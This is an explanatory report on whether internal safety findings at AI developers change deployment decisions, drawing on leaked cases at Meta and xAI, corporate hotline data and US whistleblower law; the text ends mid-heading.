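# Whether internal safety findings at AI developers lead to action

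## From an internal finding to a deployment decision

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Their employees therefore tend to learn of dangerous behaviour before customers, regulators or journalists do. A tester might discover that a new model gives real help with a cyberattack, or an engineer might notice that a safety filter fails in some languages. The company can then postpone the launch, fix the fault, limit access, or carry on as planned. How often do such findings change the plan, and why?

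Outsiders have a hard time finding out whether a safety finding affected a deployment decision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, points out that most public knowledge of developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to disclose. Test results stay in internal documents, and a quietly postponed launch looks the same from outside as one that was never scheduled. Former employees are not always free to talk either. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

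### Findings, actions and acknowledgements

An internal safety finding is evidence of a risk, produced or noticed by people working for or inside a developer, before or after release. It may be a test result, an alert from software that monitors the model in use, an incident that has already done some harm, or just an experienced tester's judgement that something is wrong. Such judgements are easy to dismiss because there is no score to support them, but they can come before anyone has built a test for the problem.

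A finding leads to action when it changes a deployment decision, meaning the choice to release, delay, restrict, change or withdraw a model. Telling users or authorities about the risk also counts, because it lets other people protect themselves. Deployment includes use inside the company, which can be decided before the public launch. In a survey response for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers on safety, OpenAI said that outside testers finished their work after the model was already in broad internal use. A finding from those testers could still change the public launch, but it would come too late to affect the decision to start using the model internally.

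OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy on raising concerns commits it to acknowledging a report within seven days and giving an update within thirty. This helps the person who reported, but a company could meet both deadlines without changing the model.

Someone with a finding can report it internally, to a manager, a hotline or the board, or externally, to a regulator, a court, a legislature or the press. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm by an employer against people for reporting a concern. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that employers retaliated in 57 to 67% of 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers. Those are famous cases, so the rate among ordinary reports may well be different.

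Retaliation means punishing someone because they raised a concern, and that motive is hard to establish. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and that the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that employees who remain at the company draw their own lesson from it.

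### The chain from finding to decision

After a tester finds something serious, four things still have to happen. The tester has to report it, the report has to reach somebody with authority over the release, that person has to believe it, and that person has to act on it, which usually means losing time or revenue. The numbers below are invented. They start from 100 serious findings, with each step succeeding 80% of the time, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

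| Step | Findings still alive, out of 100 (invented) | What should improve the step |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports the finding | 80 | Protected disclosure |
| The report reaches a person with authority | 64 | Board access |
| That person believes it | 51 | External auditors |
| That person acts | 41 | Depends on who can stop a release |

If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the company acts on only about 41% of its serious findings (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41), even though no single rate looks alarming. Raising one step to 95% lifts the total only to about 49%, while raising all four lifts it to 81%. A single bad step also limits the total. If the person in charge acts on only one in five of the warnings they believe, the company acts on 20% of its serious findings even when every other step works perfectly.

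Legal protection helps with the first step by making it less risky for employees to speak up. Board access gives a safety or risk officer the right to report to the directors without going through the chief executive, which provides a second route when a manager doesn't pass on a report. An external auditor is an outside person or firm that checks a company's claims or controls and reports on them. An auditor who confirms an employee's concerns may convince a sceptical executive, and may also find risks that the staff missed. None of these structures forces anyone to act on a finding. Whether a finding leads to action depends largely on stop authority, which is the power of a named person or body to prevent a release rather than only advise against it.

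In practice, the steps also affect each other, which the multiplication does not account for. At least 40% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample were discouraged by doubt that anyone would act on a report, and these were people who did eventually speak. A company known for ignoring reports at the last step will therefore probably receive fewer of them at the first step.

The example assumes that all 100 findings deserved action. In practice, tests can give wrong results, and testers sometimes misjudge what they see. A careful executive will reject some reports, so a low rate of action is not enough to show neglect.

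When a step fails, someone can escalate the unresolved concern to a higher or more independent body. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out an escalation process for embedded assessments, reviews in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Evaluators would go first to a designated senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government. According to the paper, the levels outside the developer may be difficult to build while developers take part voluntarily.

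### Who decides

At a typical frontier developer, an evaluation team runs the tests and writes up the results. An internal advisory group reads them and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or another senior executive then decides, and a committee of the board may review the decision. The details vary by company. According to the Future of Life Institute's account of published frameworks as of mid-2026, OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the leadership's decision. Anthropic's chief executive makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, normally hear of it afterwards. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk gives the approval.

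The institute found no explicitly named decision-maker for Google DeepMind and could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. xAI's framework does not specify who decides. An employee at either company could not learn from the published framework whom to persuade.

### Which cases become public

Ignored warnings become public more often than heeded ones, because nobody has much reason to call a reporter about a flaw the company fixed before launch. Suppose a company acts on 90 of 100 findings and ignores ten. Three of the ignored findings leak, and so does one of the 90 it acted on. Newspaper readers now know of four cases, three of them ignored warnings, and may reasonably conclude that the company ignores most of what its staff find. A developer's own publications have the opposite bias, because it gains more from announcing a danger it caught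 than from announcing one it released anyway.

Counting is harder still because findings differ in severity. A company that fixed 99 trivial faults but launched with one dangerous fault unfixed would have acted on 99% of its findings.

The developers do not publish even the number of findings their employees raise. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies 0 out of 10 on its item for measuring how well a whistleblowing system works, which covers the outcomes of reports, the speed of investigations and incidents of retaliation. The institute gives a 0 wherever it finds no information, so some companies may keep such figures privately. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen, by contrast, publish whistleblowing statistics every year.

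There are collections of cases, but no count. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an organisation that helps insiders find legal and expert advice, identified more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and had published 22 of them by March 2026. Six involve named insiders and sixteen rely on anonymous sources. AIWI says most of the named insiders raised their concern internally first and went outside when that failed. Its case entries show this order for four of the six: Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, and Shane Jones at Microsoft. AIWI says that in the anonymous cases, internal channels did not exist for the concern, were inadequate, or were part of the problem. Beri and Baker found a similar shift in their older cases from other industries, where half of the first reports were internal and at least 83% of the last ones were external.

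AIWI also reports that every one of the six named cases had some effect on the company. This is not a success rate, because AIWI chose from cases that had already become known and counts increased public scrutiny as an effect. Beri and Baker acknowledge the same selection problem in their sample, which includes only people whose tips eventually succeeded. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side, and a few of its anonymous cases are hardly safety findings. One concerns the slow financing of OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

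In August 2025 Reuters obtained a set of internal rules for Meta's chatbots that permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* reports that the rules ran to 200 pages and that Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and told Reuters that it had removed the guidelines in question, according to PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted 'sensual' chats with kids*. Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that, by Meta's own account, the company made the change after Reuters raised concerns. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote in a letter to Meta that the company revised the rules only after the report made them public. A better hotline would probably have done little here, because people with authority had read and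 approved the rules.

Safety teams at X, the sister company of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, repeatedly warned management in meetings and messages that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people cited in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to heise online's *Media report* on the same investigation. Widespread use of xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people digitally later caused an international uproar. Musk's public reply addressed staff departures but not the warnings. He wrote that some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", a remark that The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports alongside former employees' complaints about missing safety standards.

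Former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges in a lawsuit that he complained repeatedly to supervisors about safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation on the subject to its leadership (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). If his account is accurate, the dismissal stopped the finding just before it reached people with authority.

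Even the consequences of a leak are hard to establish. AIWI lists a French police raid among the results of the Post's story, which appeared on 2 February 2026. Branch (2026) writes in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* that French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of an investigation into illegal content. The leak probably did not cause the search, because one day is very little time to prepare one.

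AIWI is running an anonymous survey of employees at six AI developers about how their companies manage risks and concerns, and plans to publish a report. The report will not compare or rank the companies, so it may help show how common ignored findings are without showing which companies ignore them.

### Comparisons from finance and drug making

Finance and drug making have had longer than AI to count reports of problems. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, received roughly 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and 47 whistleblowers received an award, Beri and Baker note. Researchers can't tell from those figures how many of the tips were right, but they have a total to start from, which they lack for AI. In these industries, as in AI, a specialist brings bad news about a product to managers who have a launch date and a sales target, and the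 managers decide.

The main difference is that many AI risks break no law, whereas an employee who reports accounting fraud or a concealed drug risk is usually describing something illegal. Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower protections centre on violations of the law, and that a company which releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in an open letter in June 2024. Newer laws set their own thresholds for AI disclosures.

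An internal finding is more likely to move forward at nearly every step if it involves something illegal. Employees can tell whether the law protects them, executives have a reason to fear ignoring the report, and courts have a standard to judge the company by. A tester who thinks a model has, say, a 5% chance of helping someone build a weapon has none of that support, and colleagues may dispute the 5%. Results from banks and drug companies therefore probably overstate what the same structures would achieve for such a finding. They should carry over better to cases like the one at X, where the safety teams warned about images that might already be illegal.

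## Internal hotlines at listed companies

Large companies usually run a hotline where employees can report suspected misconduct by phone, web form or email, often anonymously. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed on a stock exchange to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. The firms that sell hotline software hold records of millions of reports and how companies handled them, but AI developers publish no comparable records.

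### Hotline use and later lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyses nearly two million reports from over 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX, a large seller of hotline software. It measures how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them, and how often management reviewed them. A company can collect thousands of reports and open very few, so the frequency of review is the closest of these to a measure of action, though a manager can review a report and do nothing about it.

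Companies with more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them. The two researchers' earlier summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), gives percentages for a sample that then held just over 900 companies. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between a typical user and a clearly heavier one. The heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. Welch (2020), in *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, repeated the three-year figures around the time the full paper came out.

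This is a correlation, so something other than the hotlines may explain the difference. For example, a busy hotline may reflect a troubled company. Stubben and Welch answer that troubled companies would also have more lawsuits, but they found that companies with busier hotlines had fewer. In 2018 they also found no sign that active hotlines were associated with more complaints to regulators. Welch later reported that busier hotlines were associated with fewer complaints to the federal workplace safety agency.

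A harder objection is that well-run companies may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The researchers' results make this plausible. Companies that actively used their hotlines were more profitable, and companies with weaker corporate governance used theirs less. Companies whose accounts showed signs of manipulated earnings also used their hotlines less, though the researchers leave open whether hotlines prevent manipulation or manipulators neglect their hotlines. Measuring lawsuits in later years doesn't rule out the objection, since a well-run company tends to stay well run.

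Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of whether a company fixed a problem. A company that learns of a problem early can reduce its legal costs by repairing it, but also by preparing its defence or settling quietly, neither of which would help the people at risk.

In the same data, secondhand reports were 47.7% more likely than firsthand ones to be substantiated, meaning that the company investigated and found them at least partly correct. Welch suggests that people with secondhand knowledge check the story before they come forward, while some direct witnesses with valid complaints stay silent out of fear. Welch and Penman (2021), in *The Value & Storytelling of Compliance Data*, add that reports with fewer details were on average substantiated more often. A manager who ignores vague or indirect warnings will therefore miss many that are correct.

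### What happens when someone writes in

To test corporate hotlines, Harvard business professor Eugene Soltes sent four inquiries about possible misconduct to nearly 250 companies (*Paper Versus Practice*, 2020). One fifth had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced, or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not respond in time.

*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), the working-paper version, describes the method. Soltes drew the companies at random from the large and mid-sized firms in two American stock indices and asked them for guidance in four inquiries, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Soltes sent the messages in random order over two months, allowed fourteen days for an answer and ignored automated replies. One company answered the bribery question after three weeks and blamed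 a problem with its mailbox.

Critics of hotlines say that companies set them up for show, to protect themselves in court. The broken phone lines support that view, because a company that cared about its hotline would presumably test the number occasionally. According to Soltes, neither auditors nor regulators normally checked whether hotlines worked. But around 90% of the companies answered in time, and a company that only wanted a hotline for show had little reason to answer. The sample leaned towards large companies, which are more likely to have compliance departments, so hotlines at smaller firms may be worse.

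Soltes's study shows whether companies answered hotline reports, but not whether they would have investigated them. To avoid legal trouble, he described things that might happen rather than things that had happened. Most companies asked for details, and he sent nothing further.

Soltes cites a forensic audit manager at the security company ADT, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year and that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. Employees had called at least seven times over two years about one theft scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000. The manager estimated that properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. A test that only checked whether someone answered the hotline would probably have missed this failure to investigate.

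### Reporting without consequences

A laboratory experiment published in 2023 suggests that a hotline that leads to nothing could be worse than no hotline. The experimenters put 354 students in Jena and Munich into groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, a student could take a safe payment of 100 points or a risky one that normally paid 150. Every risky choice added a 0.3% chance that the whole group would lose everything it had earned. The risky choice represented misconduct that profits one employee and endangers the company.

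In some groups, a student could spend 10 points to report a group member's risky choice anonymously, and the reported student then had a 50% chance of losing the 50-point bonus. Students in these groups made the risky choice 56% of the time, compared with 42% in groups that had no reporting system and a guaranteed bonus. Students reported only 71 of 651 risky choices, about 11%. Those who were reported made the risky choice again in the next round 81% of the time, almost exactly as often as those who were not.

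The experimenters' explanation is that a mild penalty turns a moral question into a financial one. Students who might have felt guilty about endangering their group could treat the possible fine as the cost of doing so. Only 18% of students in the groups with the weak reporting system never took the risk, compared with 30% in the groups without one.

When the experimenters changed the penalty so that a reported student always fell to 25 points for that round, risky choices dropped to about 7%. Students also reported far more of them, 19 out of 44, although reporting cost the same as before. The new penalty was both heavier and certain, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

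The evidence that the weak system did harm is less certain than the evidence that the strong one helped. If the weak system had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 42% and 56% would still appear about 5% of the time. The setting was also artificial. A report could not undo the risk already taken, and some students gave this as their reason for not reporting. An AI tester who finds a fault before launch has a better reason to report it, because the report can still prevent harm if the company is willing to change the launch.

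Research outside this laboratory supports the same conclusion about reporting, but less strongly. IZA World of Labor's *Promoting internal whistleblowing in organizations*, a research review, concludes that employees who see misconduct go unpunished become less likely to report it. However, about 60% of the studies in this field ask people what they would do in an imagined situation, and people may behave differently in a real one.

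Executives may take a lack of hotline reports as good news even when employees have given up on the hotline. Australia's securities regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 listed and unlisted companies about the year to June 2025, and 22% had received no reports. Six of those had more than 2,500 employees. Some of these companies may resolve problems earlier, but ASIC found that companies that regularly trained staff to use the system received more reports than others of similar size. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

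### How often companies confirm a report

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation substantiated 44% of the allegations it resolved, down from 46% a year earlier. NAVEX (2025) reported a rate of 42% for listed companies in North America. The Australian companies substantiated 24% on average, but this figure isn't comparable with NAVEX's rates, because NAVEX leaves out cases closed for lack of information, while ASIC counts only reports that qualify for legal protection, about 39% of the total.

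In both datasets, the company itself decides whether a report is confirmed. A low confirmation rate may mean that employees complain without cause or that investigators don't investigate thoroughly. ASIC found that companies which finished their investigations in under three weeks confirmed 15% of reports on average, while slower companies confirmed between 26% and 33%. Only four companies were that fast, so this is weak evidence at most.

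At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, anonymous reports made up 55% of all reports in 2025, and companies substantiated 34% of them, compared with 50% of named reports. Anonymous reports are harder to substantiate partly because investigators often need to ask a follow-up question, and only 31% of anonymous reporters ever returned to the system, where they could have answered one. Employees also more often stay anonymous when they complain about rude or unfair treatment, which is hard to prove, and more often give their name when they report a data leak, which leaves records. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that anonymous reporters are less honest.

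Soltes found that 13% of companies openly discouraged anonymous reports, and that these companies were more likely to have recent regulatory violations or signs of weak internal controls. A company may legitimately want names because they speed up investigations, but the companies that discouraged anonymity probably had more to report than others.

In 2025, organisations in NAVEX's data took no action in 13.7% of cases where they had substantiated the report, a five-year low. The share was 22.4% for environment, health and safety cases, about twice the 10.5% for workplace conduct. Across all subjects, the share was 35.9% at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees. Some of these cases may have needed no further action, for instance because someone had already repaired the hazard.

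### Technical warnings

Hotline reports are most often about personnel matters. Workplace conduct, including harassment, discrimination and general personnel complaints, made up about 48% of reports in NAVEX's 2025 data. In ASIC's survey, 68% of companies said their most common subject was mistreatment, disputes or grievances at work. Personnel matters were also the largest group in Stubben and Welch's data, according to an interview with Welch in *Report on Whistleblower Reporting* (Fox). Product quality and safety, the category closest to a warning about an AI model, accounted for 0.69% of reports.

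| Subject of report (NAVEX, 2025) | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiated | Median days to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product quality and safety | 0.69% | 18% | 69% | 36 |
| Health and safety | 6.60% | 30% | 64% | 23 |
| Data privacy | 5.30% | 8% | 74% | 26 |
| Harassment | 4.62% | 41% | 45% | 30 |
| Discrimination | 5.59% | 40% | 32% | 32 |
| Retaliation | 1.20% | 31% | 16% | 35 |

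Companies confirmed 69% of product reports, up from 46% in 2022. This is encouraging for testers at AI developers who report a finding, but employees probably take most product problems to an engineer or manager first, and the few that reach a hotline may be unusually clear. Investigators can also check whether a factory skipped an inspection much more easily than they can confirm an estimate of how likely a model is to cause harm.

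Slow investigations are another problem. The median product report took 36 days to close in 2025, up from 20 the year before. If a tester reports a fault two weeks before a launch, an investigation at that pace would end about three weeks after the launch.

The hotline data also can't show whether a company changed a release. NAVEX sorts the outcomes of substantiated reports into discipline, dismissal or other separation, training, policy change, referral, no action and "other". A company that delayed a product because of a report would have to record this under "other" or perhaps "policy change", which made up 7.1% of outcomes in 2025. The categories suit cases where somebody broke a rule, but when a model is dangerous there may be no one to discipline, and the useful response is to fix the model or withhold it.

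Welch and Penman use the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart after launch in 1986, as an example of a technical warning that was not acted on. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The temperature that day was 36 degrees. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, refused to sign off, and a supervisor signed instead. Welch and Penman put the probability of a seal failure at 99%, using the records of all earlier flights, including those on which the seals came back undamaged. NASA already had the warning from named experts, so a hotline would have added little. A fuller analysis of the flight records might have persuaded the managers, and a rule that one refusal stops the launch would have stopped it even if they were not persuaded.

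## Whistleblower laws in American finance

An employee who calls a company hotline risks retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report fraud, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adds rewards for people who report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Researchers have since studied who comes forward, how often punished employees win their cases, and whether companies commit less fraud as a result.

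Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The law professor Richard Moberly (2007) cites Sherron Watkins at Enron and Cynthia Cooper at WorldCom as famous examples of employees who helped expose the scandals. Watkins took her concerns to Enron's chairman in August 2001. He passed them to the company's usual law firm, which saw no need for a wider investigation, and Enron went bankrupt that December. Cooper, who ran internal audit at WorldCom, went to the head of the board's audit committee in June 2002, although the finance chief had asked her to postpone her audit. By the end of the month, WorldCom had fired the finance chief and announced a $3.8 billion misstatement.

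The two cases differed in other ways, so the audit committee may not explain their different outcomes. Congress nevertheless wrote Cooper's route into law. Sarbanes-Oxley requires a complaints procedure and makes the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts, responsible for it.

### How the two laws work

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law protects | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries, their contractors and credit rating agencies | People who report a possible securities violation to the SEC |
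| Who must receive the report | A supervisor, an internal investigator, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC |
| Where a punished employee complains | The Labor Department, within 180 days | A federal court, usually within six years |
| What the employee can win | The job back, lost pay with interest, legal costs and other losses | The job back, double the lost pay with interest, legal costs |
| Reward for the report | None | 10% to 30% of the money collected, if the penalties exceed $1 million |

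Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who tell a manager that they suspect fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules, as long as the suspicion is reasonable. For example, an analyst who reports that sales figures seem false is protected even if the figures turn out to be correct. If the company then fires the analyst, the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, OSHA, investigates. If there is no final decision after 180 days, the analyst can take the case to a federal court.

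The analyst has to show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, but not that it was the main reason. The company can then win only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the analyst anyway, as ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025) explains. On paper this favours employees, who have to prove more in most American employment cases.

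If the analyst wins, they get a job or money, but the managers and directors still decide whether to correct the sales figures, unless a regulator intervenes.

Under Dodd-Frank, the analyst sends the information to the SEC instead, anonymously if a lawyer submits it. The SEC pays only for original information that the analyst volunteers and that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the agency decides what percentage of the money collected to award. Useful information and help with the investigation raise the award, while delay or a part in the fraud lowers it. If the maximum award would probably be below $5 million, the SEC normally starts from the full 30%. The analyst could therefore expect $3 million if the SEC collected $10 million in the case.

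The award is a percentage of the money collected, so a whistleblower gets nothing if the penalty is never paid. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower identified witnesses and documents and saved investigators a lot of time, but the SEC had collected no money by the time of its decision and paid no award.

A whistleblower also earns nothing if their warning persuades the company to correct its accounts before it breaks the law, because there is no penalty to share. If a scheme for AI also based rewards on fines, it would pay a tester whose report stopped a dangerous release less than someone who reported the same fault after it had caused harm.

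### Who exposed fraud before the SEC paid rewards

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who first exposed each of 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, before Dodd-Frank. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits against companies with more than $750 million in assets, leaving out lawsuits that courts dismissed or that settled for small sums.

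Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than any other group. Industry regulators and the media exposed about 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. An earlier draft gave somewhat higher shares for the first three groups, including 19% for employees. The draft also found that people with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered only 35% of the cases before Sarbanes-Oxley and just over half afterwards.

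Like other collections of public cases, the sample leaves out warnings that companies heeded, so it can't be used to estimate how often companies listen to their staff. The study does show that the people paid to check the accounts missed many serious frauds that employees knew about.

Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became known, 82% said that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. These are the employees' own accounts, and those who stayed anonymous may have fared better. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* concludes that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing" (quoted in Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?*, 2010), except for those who can claim a share of money recovered for the government.

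Such rewards existed in health care, where companies often bill the government, because the False Claims Act pays people who expose fraud against the government. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in the sample, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, and fraudulent billing may be easier for staff to notice than other fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no increase in frivolous lawsuits where rewards were available, which suggests that the rewards did not mainly attract opportunists.

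Moberly (2007), in *Testimony of Richard E. Moberly*, told a House committee that whistleblowers bear most of the burden of a disclosure, while almost all the benefits go to others. That imbalance is why money matters here. A law against retaliation can at best return employees to where they were before they reported, and even a fully compensated employee has spent years in litigation for other people's benefit.

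### How rarely punished employees won

Advocates welcomed Sarbanes-Oxley as one of the strongest whistleblower laws in the world. For *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly read more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years and found that employees won 3.6% of the cases that OSHA decided and 6.5% of appeals. According to the D&O Diary, a blog on the legal liability of company directors, the 3.6% covers the 361 cases that OSHA had decided by July 2005, out of 470 filed. About 13 employees had therefore won. Some of the 109 cases that OSHA had not decided may have ended in settlements.

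Many claims failed on legal limits before anyone decided why the company had punished the employee. For example, employees then had only 90 days to complain, a period Dodd-Frank later doubled. Moberly also found that OSHA had misapplied the burden of proof in employers' favor. According to Compliance Week, employers won almost 90% of the claims that got past the legal limits.

The success rate did not improve over time. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported that by the middle of 2010 the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066. Lawyers for companies blamed the quality of the complaints. They had a point, because an employee with a bad performance review may see a whistleblower claim as a last resort, and a company facing a strong claim has good reason to settle before a decision. A low success rate alone could therefore result from weak claims or from bad judging.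 Moberly's reading of the decisions is better evidence, since an investigator who applies the wrong test makes a mistake whether or not the claim deserves to succeed.

The claims also leave out retaliation that the law deterred. Some managers will have kept a troublesome accountant because a lawyer warned them about Sarbanes-Oxley, and those accountants had no reason to file a claim. But employees deciding whether to speak up can more easily see the people who lost their claims than the people the law protected.

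### Digital Realty v. Somers

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him. He had not contacted the SEC. He had also missed the deadline for filing a Labor Department complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley, so he sued under Dodd-Frank.

In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and the court held that this definition also applies to the law's ban on retaliation. An employee who reports a problem only to the company can still sue under Sarbanes-Oxley, with its short deadline and single back pay, but can't sue for double back pay under Dodd-Frank.

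Protection under Dodd-Frank can therefore depend on when an employee contacts the SEC. If an employee informs the SEC in the morning and a manager in the afternoon, the law protects both reports, even if the company never learns of the first. It does not protect an employee who goes to the manager first and is fired for it that afternoon, before contacting the SEC. A cautious lawyer will advise contacting the SEC before speaking to anyone at work.

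Some employees may have taken that advice. Tips to the SEC rose 18%, from about 4,480 in the 2017 financial year to about 5,280 in 2018, and Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) attributes the increase partly to the ruling. The increase is weak evidence, though, because tips had been growing before the ruling and grew much faster in later years.

### Murray v. UBS

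Trevor Murray, a securities strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, complained that colleagues were pressing him to "skew his research". Five to six months later, UBS let him go in a round of job cuts. A jury found in his favour, but a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, overturned the verdict because he had not proved "retaliatory intent".

In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer was hostile. A manager who dismisses a whistleblower without a grudge, only because clients find that person awkward, still breaks the law. This was a gain for employees because motive is hard to prove.

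In February 2025, Murray lost the verdict again when a divided Second Circuit panel found that the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too broadly. The judge had told jurors that it meant anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The panel ruled that a contributing factor "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision", as quoted in Insurance Journal (2025). UBS no longer owed the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills. The appeals court ordered a new trial, according to the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2025).

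The two definitions require different evidence. Complaining about one's manager tends to make dismissal more likely, and under the judge's instruction a jury might have found that sufficient. The appeals court required proof that the complaint contributed to this particular dismissal. UBS could point to its job cuts, and there was evidence at the trial that Murray's manager had considered finding him another post.

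Murray petitioned the Supreme Court again in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), where he counted eight appeals courts that use the definition the Second Circuit had rejected. He also argued that the new rule would stop employees from relying on what the employer knew and how soon the dismissal followed, which is often their only evidence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025. Murray had sued in 2014. Eleven years later, he had won once at the Supreme Court but had received no money from the verdict and faced the prospect of a second trial. The Second Circuit covers New York, so its stricter definition now applies to much of the American financial industry.

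### Tips and awards at the SEC

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 financial year, somewhat more than in 2024. Two people sent roughly 12,000 of them, and had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, the total rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000, an increase of more than a third.

SEC payments to whistleblowers have varied widely. The agency awarded more than $255 million in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), but only about $60 million to 48 people in 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in 2026. Smoak's law firm, which represents whistleblowers, still considers the agency stingier than in earlier years.

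The average SEC whistleblower award is a poor guide to what someone who comes forward can expect. By August, three people had received nearly 90% of the money awarded so far in the 2026 financial year, according to *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026). Most people who apply get nothing. In 2025, the SEC's final orders refused awards to 275 people, nearly six for every person it paid. Common reasons were that the information had not contributed to the case or that the person had never sent it to the SEC in the required form.

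Most tips lead to no visible action. The SEC (2026) announced that it filed 348 enforcement actions in its 2026 financial year, of which 113 followed from earlier criminal convictions, injunctions or similar orders. Even if each of the 235 new cases had started with a different person's tip, they would amount to less than 2% of the 15,000 tips that the SEC received the previous year from everyone but the two mass senders. Many of the other tips were surely wrong, trivial or about the same events. Still, the SEC may also ignore a warning that an employee reports because the company ignored it.

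Rewards also depend on how active the regulator is. According to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*, the SEC brought 22% fewer actions in 2026 than in 2025. The agency objects that case counts are an incomplete measure of enforcement, but fewer cases now still mean fewer penalties for whistleblowers to share in later.

### Whether companies behave better

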